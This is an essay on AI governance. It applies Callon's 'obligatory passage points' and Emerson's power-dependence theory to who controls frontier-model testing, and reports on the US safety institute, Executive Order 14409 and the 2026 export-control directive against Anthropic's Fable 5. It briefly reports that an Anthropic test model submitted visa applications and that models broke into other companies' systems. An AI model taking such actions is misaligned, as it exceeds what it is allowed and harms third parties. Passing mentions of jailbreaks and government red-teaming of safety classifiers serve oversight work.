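# Obligatory passage points in AI governance and who controls them

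## What is an obligatory passage point, and how can one recognise it?

An obligatory passage point is a position in a network of actors that others must go through to get what they want. The term belongs to actor-network theory, a school of sociology that began in France; the essay *Networks*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, takes a 1981 paper by Michel Callon and Bruno Latour as its starting point. Its sociologists study power by following the ties between people, organisations and things, and they hold that actors and ties shape each other. Callon developed the idea of an obligatory passage point in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), a study of an attempt to farm scallops in Brittany.

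The idea is useful in AI governance because many organisations offer checks for companies to pass before they release a model. A government body offers to test new models, a non-profit offers to evaluate them, and an auditor offers a certificate. Supporters of each describe it as a step that no serious company can skip, but some of these steps do not stop anyone. We can use "checkpoint" as a neutral word for any test, permission or resource that someone presents as necessary, whether or not companies can avoid it. A bypass is a way to reach the same goal without going through the checkpoint. The power of refusal is the checkpoint holder's ability to stop or delay those who come to it.

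Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer releases it to customers. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models; the British and American ones have both changed their names since they were founded. Third-party evaluators, which belong to neither the developer nor the government, test models or examine a developer's safety practices. Auditors have the narrower job of checking a developer against a stated standard and reporting whether it complies.

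All of them depend on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Large cloud companies own much of it. According to *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026), these companies have given up the arm's-length contracts that used to be normal in the technology industry, and now partner with, invest in and buy firms at every layer of the AI business.

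### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest, in the west of Brittany, to talk about scallops. Starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost emptied the beds there. In St Brieuc Bay, on the north coast, the catch was falling too, though more slowly. Boats there stayed in port for half the year because the scallops lose their coral (the roe) in spring and summer, and customers prefer them with it.

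Three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for marine research, had a possible remedy. On a trip to Japan, they had seen growers sink lines of collectors in the sea. A collector is a netted bag containing a support, where scallop larvae can attach themselves and grow out of reach of predators. When the young scallops were large enough, the growers scattered them on the sea bed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether this would work in Brittany. The Breton scallop, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species from the Japanese one. Scientists had hardly studied it, and the fishermen had seen only the adults that came up in their dredges. The scheme depended on whether the larvae of *Pecten maximus* anchor, that is, attach themselves to a support early in life.

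The researchers turned this question in marine biology into a problem for three other parties. The fishermen, as the researchers described them, were fishing the bay to the last shellfish and would ruin themselves, but they understood their long-term interest and so would want the stock restored. Fellow scientists wanted to advance knowledge and had to admit that they knew nothing about this subject. The scallops needed to survive. None of the three could achieve their goal unaided, and each first needed someone to find out about anchoring, which the researchers had a programme to do. Callon calls this step problematisation. Anyone who claims to be unavoidable does some version of this. They say what other people want, show that something prevents them from getting it, and present their own project as the only way to get it.

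It made the three researchers indispensable, on paper. At that stage nobody had yet tested the arrangement on a single larva or fisherman.

Callon counts the scallops among the parties, though he knows this looks eccentric. He uses the same vocabulary for shellfish and people so as not to decide in advance which of them will matter, and he warns in a footnote against attributing motives to the scallops. Including them makes practical sense because the plan required both larvae and fishermen to behave in certain ways, and it could fail if either did not.

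Next the researchers had to make the position hold. Callon calls this interessement, from the Latin for being in between. A secures B by cutting or weakening B's ties to C, D and E, who would otherwise draw B into some other role. The bags physically separated the larvae from starfish, from currents that would carry them off, and from the fishermen's dredges. The researchers also held meetings with representatives of the fishermen's professional organisations, where they showed them curves of the declining stock and told them about the Japanese results. They did not try to persuade the fishermen as a whole. To other scientists they presented literature reviews, which found that nothing was known.

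It worked for a while, with a good deal of adjustment. Four of the researchers' six lines functioned properly until other things interfered. Larvae anchored better in the inner bay, where the tidal currents are weakest, and mostly in the last five metres above the sea floor. Supports made of straw or broom were too dense to let the water circulate. The number of anchored larvae never came near Japanese levels, so the scientific colleagues had to decide how many were enough to establish that the species anchors. In return, they required the researchers to acknowledge earlier work that had predicted the result. The fishermen's delegates agreed to everything beforehand.

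At a meeting in the Oceanographic Centre at Brest in November 1974, three men spoke for the whole bay. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops on the sea floor, a few delegates represented the fishermen, and a handful of people at conferences represented the profession. In each case, Callon asks whether the rest of the group will act as its representatives did.

In the following years the researchers put their nets out again, but the collectors stayed empty. The researchers blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. The scallops from the one good season were still growing at the bottom of the bay, in a reserve with a concrete belt around it. One Christmas Eve, when scallop prices were at their seasonal peak, a crowd of fishermen went in and took them. The researchers' colleagues, their laboratory director and the bodies that had agreed to pay for the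 experiment grew sceptical, as did the researchers themselves. At this point Callon asks, "Is anchorage an obligatory passage point?"

His question shows that a passage point starts as a claim, partly about how the world works and partly about what other people want. Either part can fail, and in St Brieuc Bay both did. The empty collectors undermined the factual claim, since knowing how to anchor larvae is no use if larvae seldom anchor. The fishermen gave up the goal that the researchers had assigned to them and took the money. This differs from a bypass, because they had no rival method of restocking the bay, and a holder who watches only for bypasses will miss it.

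After the setback, the researchers changed their equipment and began a campaign to educate the fishermen. Callon mentions in a note that by 1984 the fishermen of the bay were earning about £25,000 a year after expenses for five hours' work a week over half the year, which he attributes to the alliances of the previous decade. The study is limited as evidence because it covers a single case, which Callon reconstructed from reports, records of meetings and about twenty interviews, and deliberately told from the researchers' side. He shows how people can build such a position and lose it, but one case cannot show how often such claims succeed or what the successful ones have in common.

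### Power as dependence

An older theory is more useful for explaining how strong a position is once somebody occupies it. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) complained that sociologists called people or groups powerful without saying over whom, even though a person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. Emerson argued that power is a property of the relation between two parties, and that one party's power over the other rests on how much the other needs it.

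He made this precise with two variables. The dependence of A on B rises with A's investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and it falls as those goals become easier for A to reach outside the relation. The cost of the alternatives counts: a second supplier at ten times the price reduces dependence only a little. Power is then the mirror image. In Emerson's notation,

P(A over B) = D(B on A),

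where the left side is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome and the right side is B's dependence on A. The same equation holds with the letters exchanged, since each side usually needs something from the other, and the difference between the two powers is what he calls the power advantage.

The word "could" matters in that definition because power in this sense is a potential. Observers can see it only when A asks for something that B would rather not give. If a developer has been happy to grant every request an evaluator has made, those requests are no evidence for or against the evaluator's power.

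Emerson also described four ways an unequal relation tends to change. The weaker side can care less about the goal, as the fishermen did. It can look for other ways to reach the goal. In his example, home builders who all depend on one lender are ready to welcome a second. It can raise the stronger side's stake in the relation, usually by giving it prestige, which is easy to give and which many people value highly. Or it can join forces with others in the same position, so that the stronger side can no longer play them off against one another. Emerson distinguishes these moves, which alter the balance, from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its own values until the demand no longer hurts but remains just as dependent. For example, a company whose engineers come to regard outside testing as ordinary good practice would comply more willingly but depend on the tester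 just as much.

It is unclear how far this applies to companies and governments. Emerson meant it to apply to groups as well as persons, but he built it on research into small groups. The two experiments he reports are about conformity within such groups. Members conformed more when they had more invested in the group and less when other groups accepted them. He also left open how the two variables combine, so the equation is a guide to which position is stronger and why, but can't be used to calculate a number.

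### Four tests

Callon's case and Emerson's theory together suggest four questions to put to any checkpoint:

1. Must everyone who has the goal come here?
2. What does the cheapest bypass cost?
3. Can the holder refuse?
4. Who can close the checkpoint, or move it?

To say who must pass through a point, one has to name the goal they are pursuing. A developer might have to pass a government body's test to win a government contract, but not to sell to its ordinary customers. The test might also bind small companies that need the body's endorsement but not the largest companies. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman give a reason to expect that some points bind nearly everyone. On standard models, many networks grow lopsided, with a few nodes becoming central, and whoever has authority over those nodes has an advantage over everybody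 who needs the network. This contradicts the common assumption that globalisation would spread power more widely.

The difficulty of bypassing a checkpoint is a measure of Emerson's second variable, the availability of the goal elsewhere. Few checkpoints are as unavoidable as a mountain pass. Most can be bypassed with some expense, delay, damage to reputation or legal risk, and a checkpoint is obligatory in practice when even the least of these burdens outweighs the value of the goal. Law often makes a checkpoint harder to bypass, for example by forbidding companies to sell medicines without approval. The difficulty also changes over time, partly because of how the checkpoint's holder behaves. Emerson's home builders would want a second lender even more if the first began to make unreasonable demands, and export controls on chips similarly give the buyers they shut out a motive to make their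 own. Farrell and Newman likewise argue that policymakers need to understand the overuse of such positions and how the targeted states respond.

Farrell and Newman distinguish two advantages that a central position in a network can give. One is information, because whoever controls a node can watch the traffic that passes through it. The other is the ability to deny others access to the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, quotes their formula that states can "gather information or choke off economic and information flows". The two advantages often occur together, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second. A safety institute that sees every new model weeks before release but cannot delay any of them has information without the power to refuse. That information may still be useful, particularly if the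 institute can pass it to someone who can refuse.

Farrell and Newman add that to gain either advantage from its position, a state needs legal jurisdiction over the node and domestic institutions capable of using it. They check this against two cases in which American jurisdiction and institutions vary, the internet and the SWIFT system for messages between banks, and find what they expected. As they acknowledge, two cases show only that the argument is plausible. For a checkpoint in AI, the argument implies looking for the rule, contract or physical control that would let its holder refuse. A record of past refusals is good evidence of that power, but the lack of one is ambiguous because, as Emerson explains, the holder may be powerless or may never have needed to ask for anything unwelcome.

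The organisation formally in charge of a checkpoint may not control it. In the late 1950s Britain began to develop the TSR.2, a strike and reconnaissance aircraft. The Ministry of Supply wanted one firm to coordinate the whole project, so it made Vickers, soon part of the new British Aircraft Corporation, the prime contractor. Every decision about the aircraft was formally supposed to go through that firm, but a number of committees actually ran the project. The ministry awarded many of the most important contracts directly. The designers unanimously wanted Rolls-Royce to build the engines, but the ministry chose Bristol Siddeley, apparently with mergers among engine makers in mind. Air force planners talked to suppliers without the corporation and changed specifications that it had thought settled. Suppliers who wanted a better decision on costs appealed over its head. The corporation controlled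 only about 30 per cent of the spending on the aircraft.

The government cancelled the TSR.2 in April 1965 and took out an option on an American aircraft, the F-111. Rising costs, exploding engines and a change of government all contributed, so weak central control explains at most part of the outcome. But the corporation's position still fails the tests for an obligatory passage point. Its supposed subordinates could easily bypass it by telephoning the ministry, the ministry could reopen that route whenever it liked, and the customer could turn to another aircraft.

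Whoever can change the routes therefore has more power than whoever controls a point on one of them. Vertesi and colleagues make this point about the AI industry, drawing on the sociologist Manuel Castells. He argues that the highest form of power in an information society belongs to those who "program" networks, by setting their purpose, and "switch" them, by deciding what connects to what. In AI, this power could belong to a legislature, which can abolish an institute or make its tests compulsory, a developer, which can replace one evaluator with another, or a cloud company, which can change the terms for using its chips. The person who runs a checkpoint from day to day may have little say in whether it exists next year.

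### More than one passage point

In Callon's account, three parties with three aims converge on one question and one team. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, call this a kind of "funnelling" and object that it forces the analyst to tell the story from the viewpoint of whoever is at the narrow end, usually a manager, an entrepreneur or a scientist. They argue that in most joint work, several people try to make themselves indispensable at the same time. The result is a many-to-many arrangement in which several passage points coexist and the parties bargain over all of them.

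Star and Griesemer's own case is the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded it and chose its first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell. Grinnell wanted data for theories about how environment limits the range of species. Alexander wanted a lasting record of Californian wildlife and had little interest in the theories. Amateur collectors wanted to camp, collect and help conservation, trappers and farmers wanted payment for animals, and the university wanted to serve the people of the state. Star and Griesemer hold that cooperation does not require consensus, and these people worked together without agreeing about what the museum was for.

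Shared "boundary objects" held the enterprise together. Star and Griesemer use this term for things flexible enough to suit each group's needs and stable enough to remain recognisable from one group to the next. Examples included specimens and a map of California, on which the collectors marked trails and campsites and the biologists marked ecological zones inside the same outline. Grinnell also insisted on strict methods for labelling, preserving and recording, which an amateur could follow without knowing any biology. Collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to meet his standard. Star and Griesemer compare it to a mesh through which the collectors' products had to pass, and note that he kept the mesh wide enough for people to keep enjoying collecting.

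So Grinnell did hold a passage point, and Alexander held another, because his museum depended on her patronage. The objection doesn't refute the concept, but it changes how one should use it. After finding one unavoidable position, one should keep looking, since someone else may hold a second that the same actors must also pass through. The answer to "who must come here?" can differ from actor to actor within one network. The passage point may also be a form or a method of measurement, in which case the people to watch are those who can rewrite it.

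Someone who cannot compel others to use a passage point has to leave their interests largely intact, or they will go elsewhere. Star and Griesemer make a large exception for coercion. Where the law forces everyone through one office, Callon's funnel is a fair description. They also call their discussion suggestive rather than conclusive and admit to a managerial bias. Their account covers the director and the patron far more fully than the collectors, and a trapper who sold animals to the museum might have described the arrangement differently.

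### Two invented examples

The organisations and figures in both examples below are made up. The examples show how the tests work when someone writes down the routes and costs.

Suppose that a developer wants to sell a new model to hospitals, and that hospitals will buy it if either a safety institute or a third-party evaluator has tested it. Both testers run their tests on the machines of the same cloud provider, because nobody else has enough suitable chips. The developer then has two routes to market:

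- developer, cloud provider, safety institute, hospitals
- developer, cloud provider, evaluator, hospitals

The developer has two routes, one through the institute and one through the evaluator, and both pass through the cloud provider. The developer can go to the evaluator if the institute refuses, but has no route left if the cloud provider does. Only the provider is therefore an obligatory passage point, although a newspaper report about the model's safety would probably mention the two testers and leave the provider out.

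Small changes to the map can change who is unavoidable. If a second cloud company buys enough chips to serve both testers, there are four routes, each provider lies on half of them, and nobody is unavoidable. If instead the institute and the evaluator agree to reject the same models, together they cover every route and become as hard to avoid as the provider, which is an example of Emerson's coalition. Counting routes also doesn't measure how hard each one is to use. An evaluator with a two-year queue still counts as a way around the institute, but a developer in a hurry would treat the institute as the only option.

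Vertesi and colleagues would see this as part of a wider pattern, in which public debate about AI safety and regulation often works as a decoy. They argue that it holds attention on technical and legal details while a small group of companies and financiers consolidates its control of chips, data centres and capital. The example shows how that could happen without anyone intending it, since the visible checkpoints are the replaceable ones. The general thesis is harder to test, because they count even sincere criticism of the industry among the things that strengthen it, which makes it difficult to say what evidence would count against them. The more modest claim, that one should look for the supplier behind the tester, does not depend on the general thesis.

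In the second example, the checkpoint is a model test that no law requires. The test takes three weeks, and each week of delay costs the developer $20 million, so going through the checkpoint costs $60 million. A developer that skips the test runs some risk of a $300 million loss, say because a customer sues over a failure and a court treats the missing test as negligence. Suppose for now that testing removes this risk completely and that the developer cares only about the average outcome. The expected cost of bypassing the checkpoint is then the probability of the loss multiplied by $300 million.

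| Chance of the loss | Expected cost of skipping | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | $60 million | Skip |
| 20% | $60 million | $60 million | Neither |
| 25% | $75 million | $60 million | Test |

The developer skips the test at 10 per cent and complies at 25 per cent. The tester's staff, methods and reputation are the same in both rows. The difference comes entirely from courts and customers, who decide how risky it is to skip the test.

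The same calculation gives a rough measure of the tester's power in Emerson's sense, which is the resistance it could overcome. At a 25 per cent risk, the developer will accept a delay of at most $75 million ÷ $20 million = 3.75 weeks, so the tester can ask for only about five more days. At 10 per cent, the limit is a week and a half, so the developer would return if the tester found a way to finish in one week, even without a change in the law.

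Two of the assumptions favour the tester. Testing rarely removes a risk altogether. If it cuts the chance of the loss from 25 per cent to 10 per cent, the developer's expected loss falls by 15 per cent of $300 million, or $45 million. Testing costs $60 million, so the developer again skips it.

The example has also assumed that the tester approves every model. If testing again removes the whole risk, complying in the 25 per cent row is $15 million cheaper than skipping. But if a refusal would cost the developer $200 million in lost sales, a chance of refusal above 7.5 per cent outweighs that saving, since 7.5 per cent of $200 million is $15 million. On these figures, a tester that refuses one model in ten will receive none if developers can avoid it. The tester can keep developers coming by refusing less often, or someone else can close the bypass so that skipping the test no longer lets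 a developer escape the consequences of a refusal.

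## Who controls government testing of frontier models in the United States?

The American safety institute cannot block the release of a model. Developers send it their models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the federal government made one company withdraw two models and asked another company to hold a model back. Officials above the institute made both decisions, apparently without relying on its tests.

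### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, under President Biden. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow its guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News.

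OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first formal agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and to collaborate on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The Commerce Department's announcement mentioned no power to delay a release and no right to publish findings against a company's wishes. The institute did publish results before the end of that year on one model from each company, after testing both jointly with its British counterpart.

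In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, but voluntary testing continued, and his department described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial models. The department was in effect claiming that CAISI was a passage point, but this claim did not bind companies or other agencies, and a year later Trump assigned the most sensitive test elsewhere.

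Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes what the access involved. The company let US and UK government testers try several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which detect jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards). The tests covered models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, some before deployment and some after, and the company says the findings helped it strengthen the classifiers. The testers saw unfinished work, which few outsiders do, but Anthropic still decided what to fix and when to release.

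Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, thought such arrangements were sufficient. It argued that if developers gave CAISI a few weeks with any model that had materially new capabilities, the government could look for threats and respond through existing channels without new legislation. The think tank also warned that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration, but a choke point appeared within six weeks under the same administration, without any new law.

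The agreements gave the institute information but no power to block a release. Its only independent leverage was publishing its findings, because a developer might lose customers over a bad result.

### The institute in November 2026

By November 2026 the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and NIST, the institute's parent agency, now uses it as the title of its AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

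The office receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP figures published by ABC News. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

The institute has also stopped publishing its results. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, says administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, days after Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Its motive is unclear. A company may want a capable government tester because it takes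 the risks seriously, or because a tester that cannot refuse is useful to it and puts little burden on it.

Two former officials told the AP that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the institute, so it is unclear what the reports contain or whether anyone alters them.

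Critics fear that the White House could politicise judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that a small office does better close to the president, where it might gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because an office can gain its superiors' attention while losing the freedom to contradict them.

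The timing helps a little in judging between them. The institute stopped publishing in June, months before the AP described the new reporting line, so the reporting line was probably not the reason. Together, though, the two changes have left officials as the institute's main audience, and its influence now depends on whether they listen. While it published, an awkward result could also reach customers, journalists and Congress. If the institute had gained influence, one would expect a larger budget or a permanent director, and it had neither in November.

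### The order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces it to April, when Anthropic announced it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. This alarmed federal officials who had until then opposed most safety measures.

The order is about hacking ability. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays down this procedure:

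1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early.
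4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer still.

CAISI does not appear in the text. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of several officials the three lead agencies must consult. An intelligence agency therefore controlled the most sensitive test, a year after the Commerce Department had called CAISI the industry's main contact.

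The procedure imposes duties only on officials, who must build the benchmark and design the framework. Developers may choose to take part. Trump also specified that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance" (official approval before release). Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under it if the review ran past 30 days.

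In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Since the benchmark is classified, no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that research centres which already do classified work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should act as independent assessors. They do not depend on developers for funding, so they have no stake in the result. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take more time and resources. The proposal would make errors easier to find, but the agencies would still control the checkpoint because they would make the final decision.

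### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Export controls normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including its own employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GovConWire, a trade publication for government contractors, reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

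The letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and it replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the weaknesses found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. It believed that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry. This account comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the dispute. An official gave Axios a broader reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats this explanation.

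According to the same article, from a publication that covers AI policy, the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and issued the compulsory order after Anthropic went ahead. The article also gives the apparent trigger for the order, a jailbreak report from Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of compute.

Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government, the British institute and several private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Cooperating with government testers did not protect Anthropic from the directive. The government also does not seem to have needed the institute for information, if a private company's report was enough to trigger the directive.

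The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, including one on access to models and their evaluation before release. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

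CAISI had a part in the models' return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the earlier safeguards too, the test results alone cannot explain why the department withdrew the models or why it let them back, and the commitments probably mattered more.

### Is this a licensing system?

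Transformer concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Its best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

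OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned to launch the model openly. His complaint shows that the request was unwelcome, so the company's compliance is evidence of the government's power. Anthropic had turned down a request to pause, and OpenAI accepted one after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have complied because it had a contract to supply AI for classified military systems, or because it shared some of the government's concern.

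The legal case against calling this licensing starts with the order. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, points out that the order does not create a permit system and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing or new statute. In its view, courts would quickly block an attempt. The June directive avoided at least part of this objection because it relied on export-control law, which is an existing statute. According to Transformer, the administration used that law for something it was not designed to do. Anthropic complied and negotiated without waiting for a court to settle the point.

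Much of the disagreement is about the word "licence", which usually implies criteria, an application and a decision that the applicant can challenge. The June directive had none of these, and it came after release. Still, there is fairly good evidence that a developer can conclude it had better ask before release even without a formal licensing law, although this evidence comes from two companies within one month.

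Some critics accept the power of refusal itself. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also wants the president to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It allows that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the administration can tell. It thinks this administration's record of punishing opponents gives little reason for trust.

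### Who gets new models first

In July the government's influence extended beyond when models were released to who could use them. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the users of its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists required government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

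This checkpoint affects organizations that want early access to a powerful model, rather than permission to release one. A bank or software company, for example, might want to find its own weaknesses before criminals do. To get access, it needs a place on the list of trusted partners. As Liu notes, the order contains no criteria for becoming one, so an applicant cannot show that it qualifies. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access before an election and leaves the other party out.

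### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official announced that it was final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The official did not immediately explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

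Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the final text, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. The text was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner published *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner wrote that outsiders could not establish, for example, which models the framework covers or whether a participating developer may still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one person's analysis.

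Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings and spoke to Axios. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review of up to 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Various officials take part, and no single office is in charge. At the briefings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over nearly finished models.

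Testing a model that is nearly ready for release gives more relevant results than testing an early version, because the model is closer to the one customers will use. But by then the developer has finished most of the work and probably fixed a launch date, so any serious change would be expensive.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. It therefore leaves out some of the strongest Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it depends on developers' cooperation.

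Smaller American companies have a different complaint. Many will probably fall outside the framework because their models are less advanced, so they avoid the review but cannot read the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Exemption could therefore put these smaller companies at a disadvantage.

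### The Super Intelligence Force

In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, took over part of the work. It has four leaders, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.

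That week the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, poor corrective action or failure to take responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the leaders, is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But according to the White House, participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force builds on an accord that AI executives signed in September and that Trump called "morally binding".

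A demand for reports provides information to whoever makes it, but so far there is no stated penalty for ignoring it. A company may still prefer to report because of what happened in June. The task force could also make the institute less important if developers take their worst news directly to Clayton and Michael.

### A request to pause research

The government's informal power faced a harder test in early December. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses their research had found. They replied in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep models from helping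 to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Perhaps the companies declined the main request and tried to meet the agency's concern in another way. They may also have agreed to more in private than they said publicly. Either way, the findings are now harder to reach, but the agency did not get a public promise to stop.

The June directive followed a request that Anthropic had turned down, so the absence of a pause on 5 December does not prove that the companies can keep refusing. But it is less clear how the government could enforce this request. In June it could take a product away from customers, whereas enforcing a pause in research would mean controlling what a company's own staff do. The nearest precedent is the part of the directive that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees. Pressure might also lead companies to report less, if they expect a request to stop work each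 time they report a discovery.

### What each instrument requires

Only the June directive imposed a legal duty on a developer.

| Instrument | What it asks | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the institute, 2024 and 2026 | Early access to new models | Voluntary to sign |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | A classified benchmark and a framework for review | No, the duties fall on officials |
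| Export-control directive, June 2026 | No access for foreign nationals to two models | Yes, it bound Anthropic |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A limited launch | No, but OpenAI complied |
| Approval of partner lists, July 2026 | Government consent to early users | Voluntary, according to the White House |
| Framework, August 2026 | Up to 30 days of access before partners get a model | Voluntary, but the text is secret |
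| Super Intelligence Force's demand, October 2026 | Prompt reports of incidents | No new rule so far |
| NSA's reported request, December 2026 | A pause in cryptography research | No known legal duty |

### The four tests

The institute fails the first test, because a developer does not have to go there to release a model. The agreements of 2024 and May 2026 cover five companies, and a sixth could launch without one. Bypassing the institute carries almost no legal penalty. A developer may lose some goodwill, and probably more since June, because snubbing the institute might annoy the department that issued the directive. That part of the institute's importance comes from its superiors. The institute cannot block a release, and it has little say over its own future. The administration has twice changed the institute's name, officials reportedly instructed it to stop publishing, and Congress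 can change its budget. The institute is therefore a source of expertise for whoever controls the real checkpoint, and its tests may still matter a great deal if those people use them.

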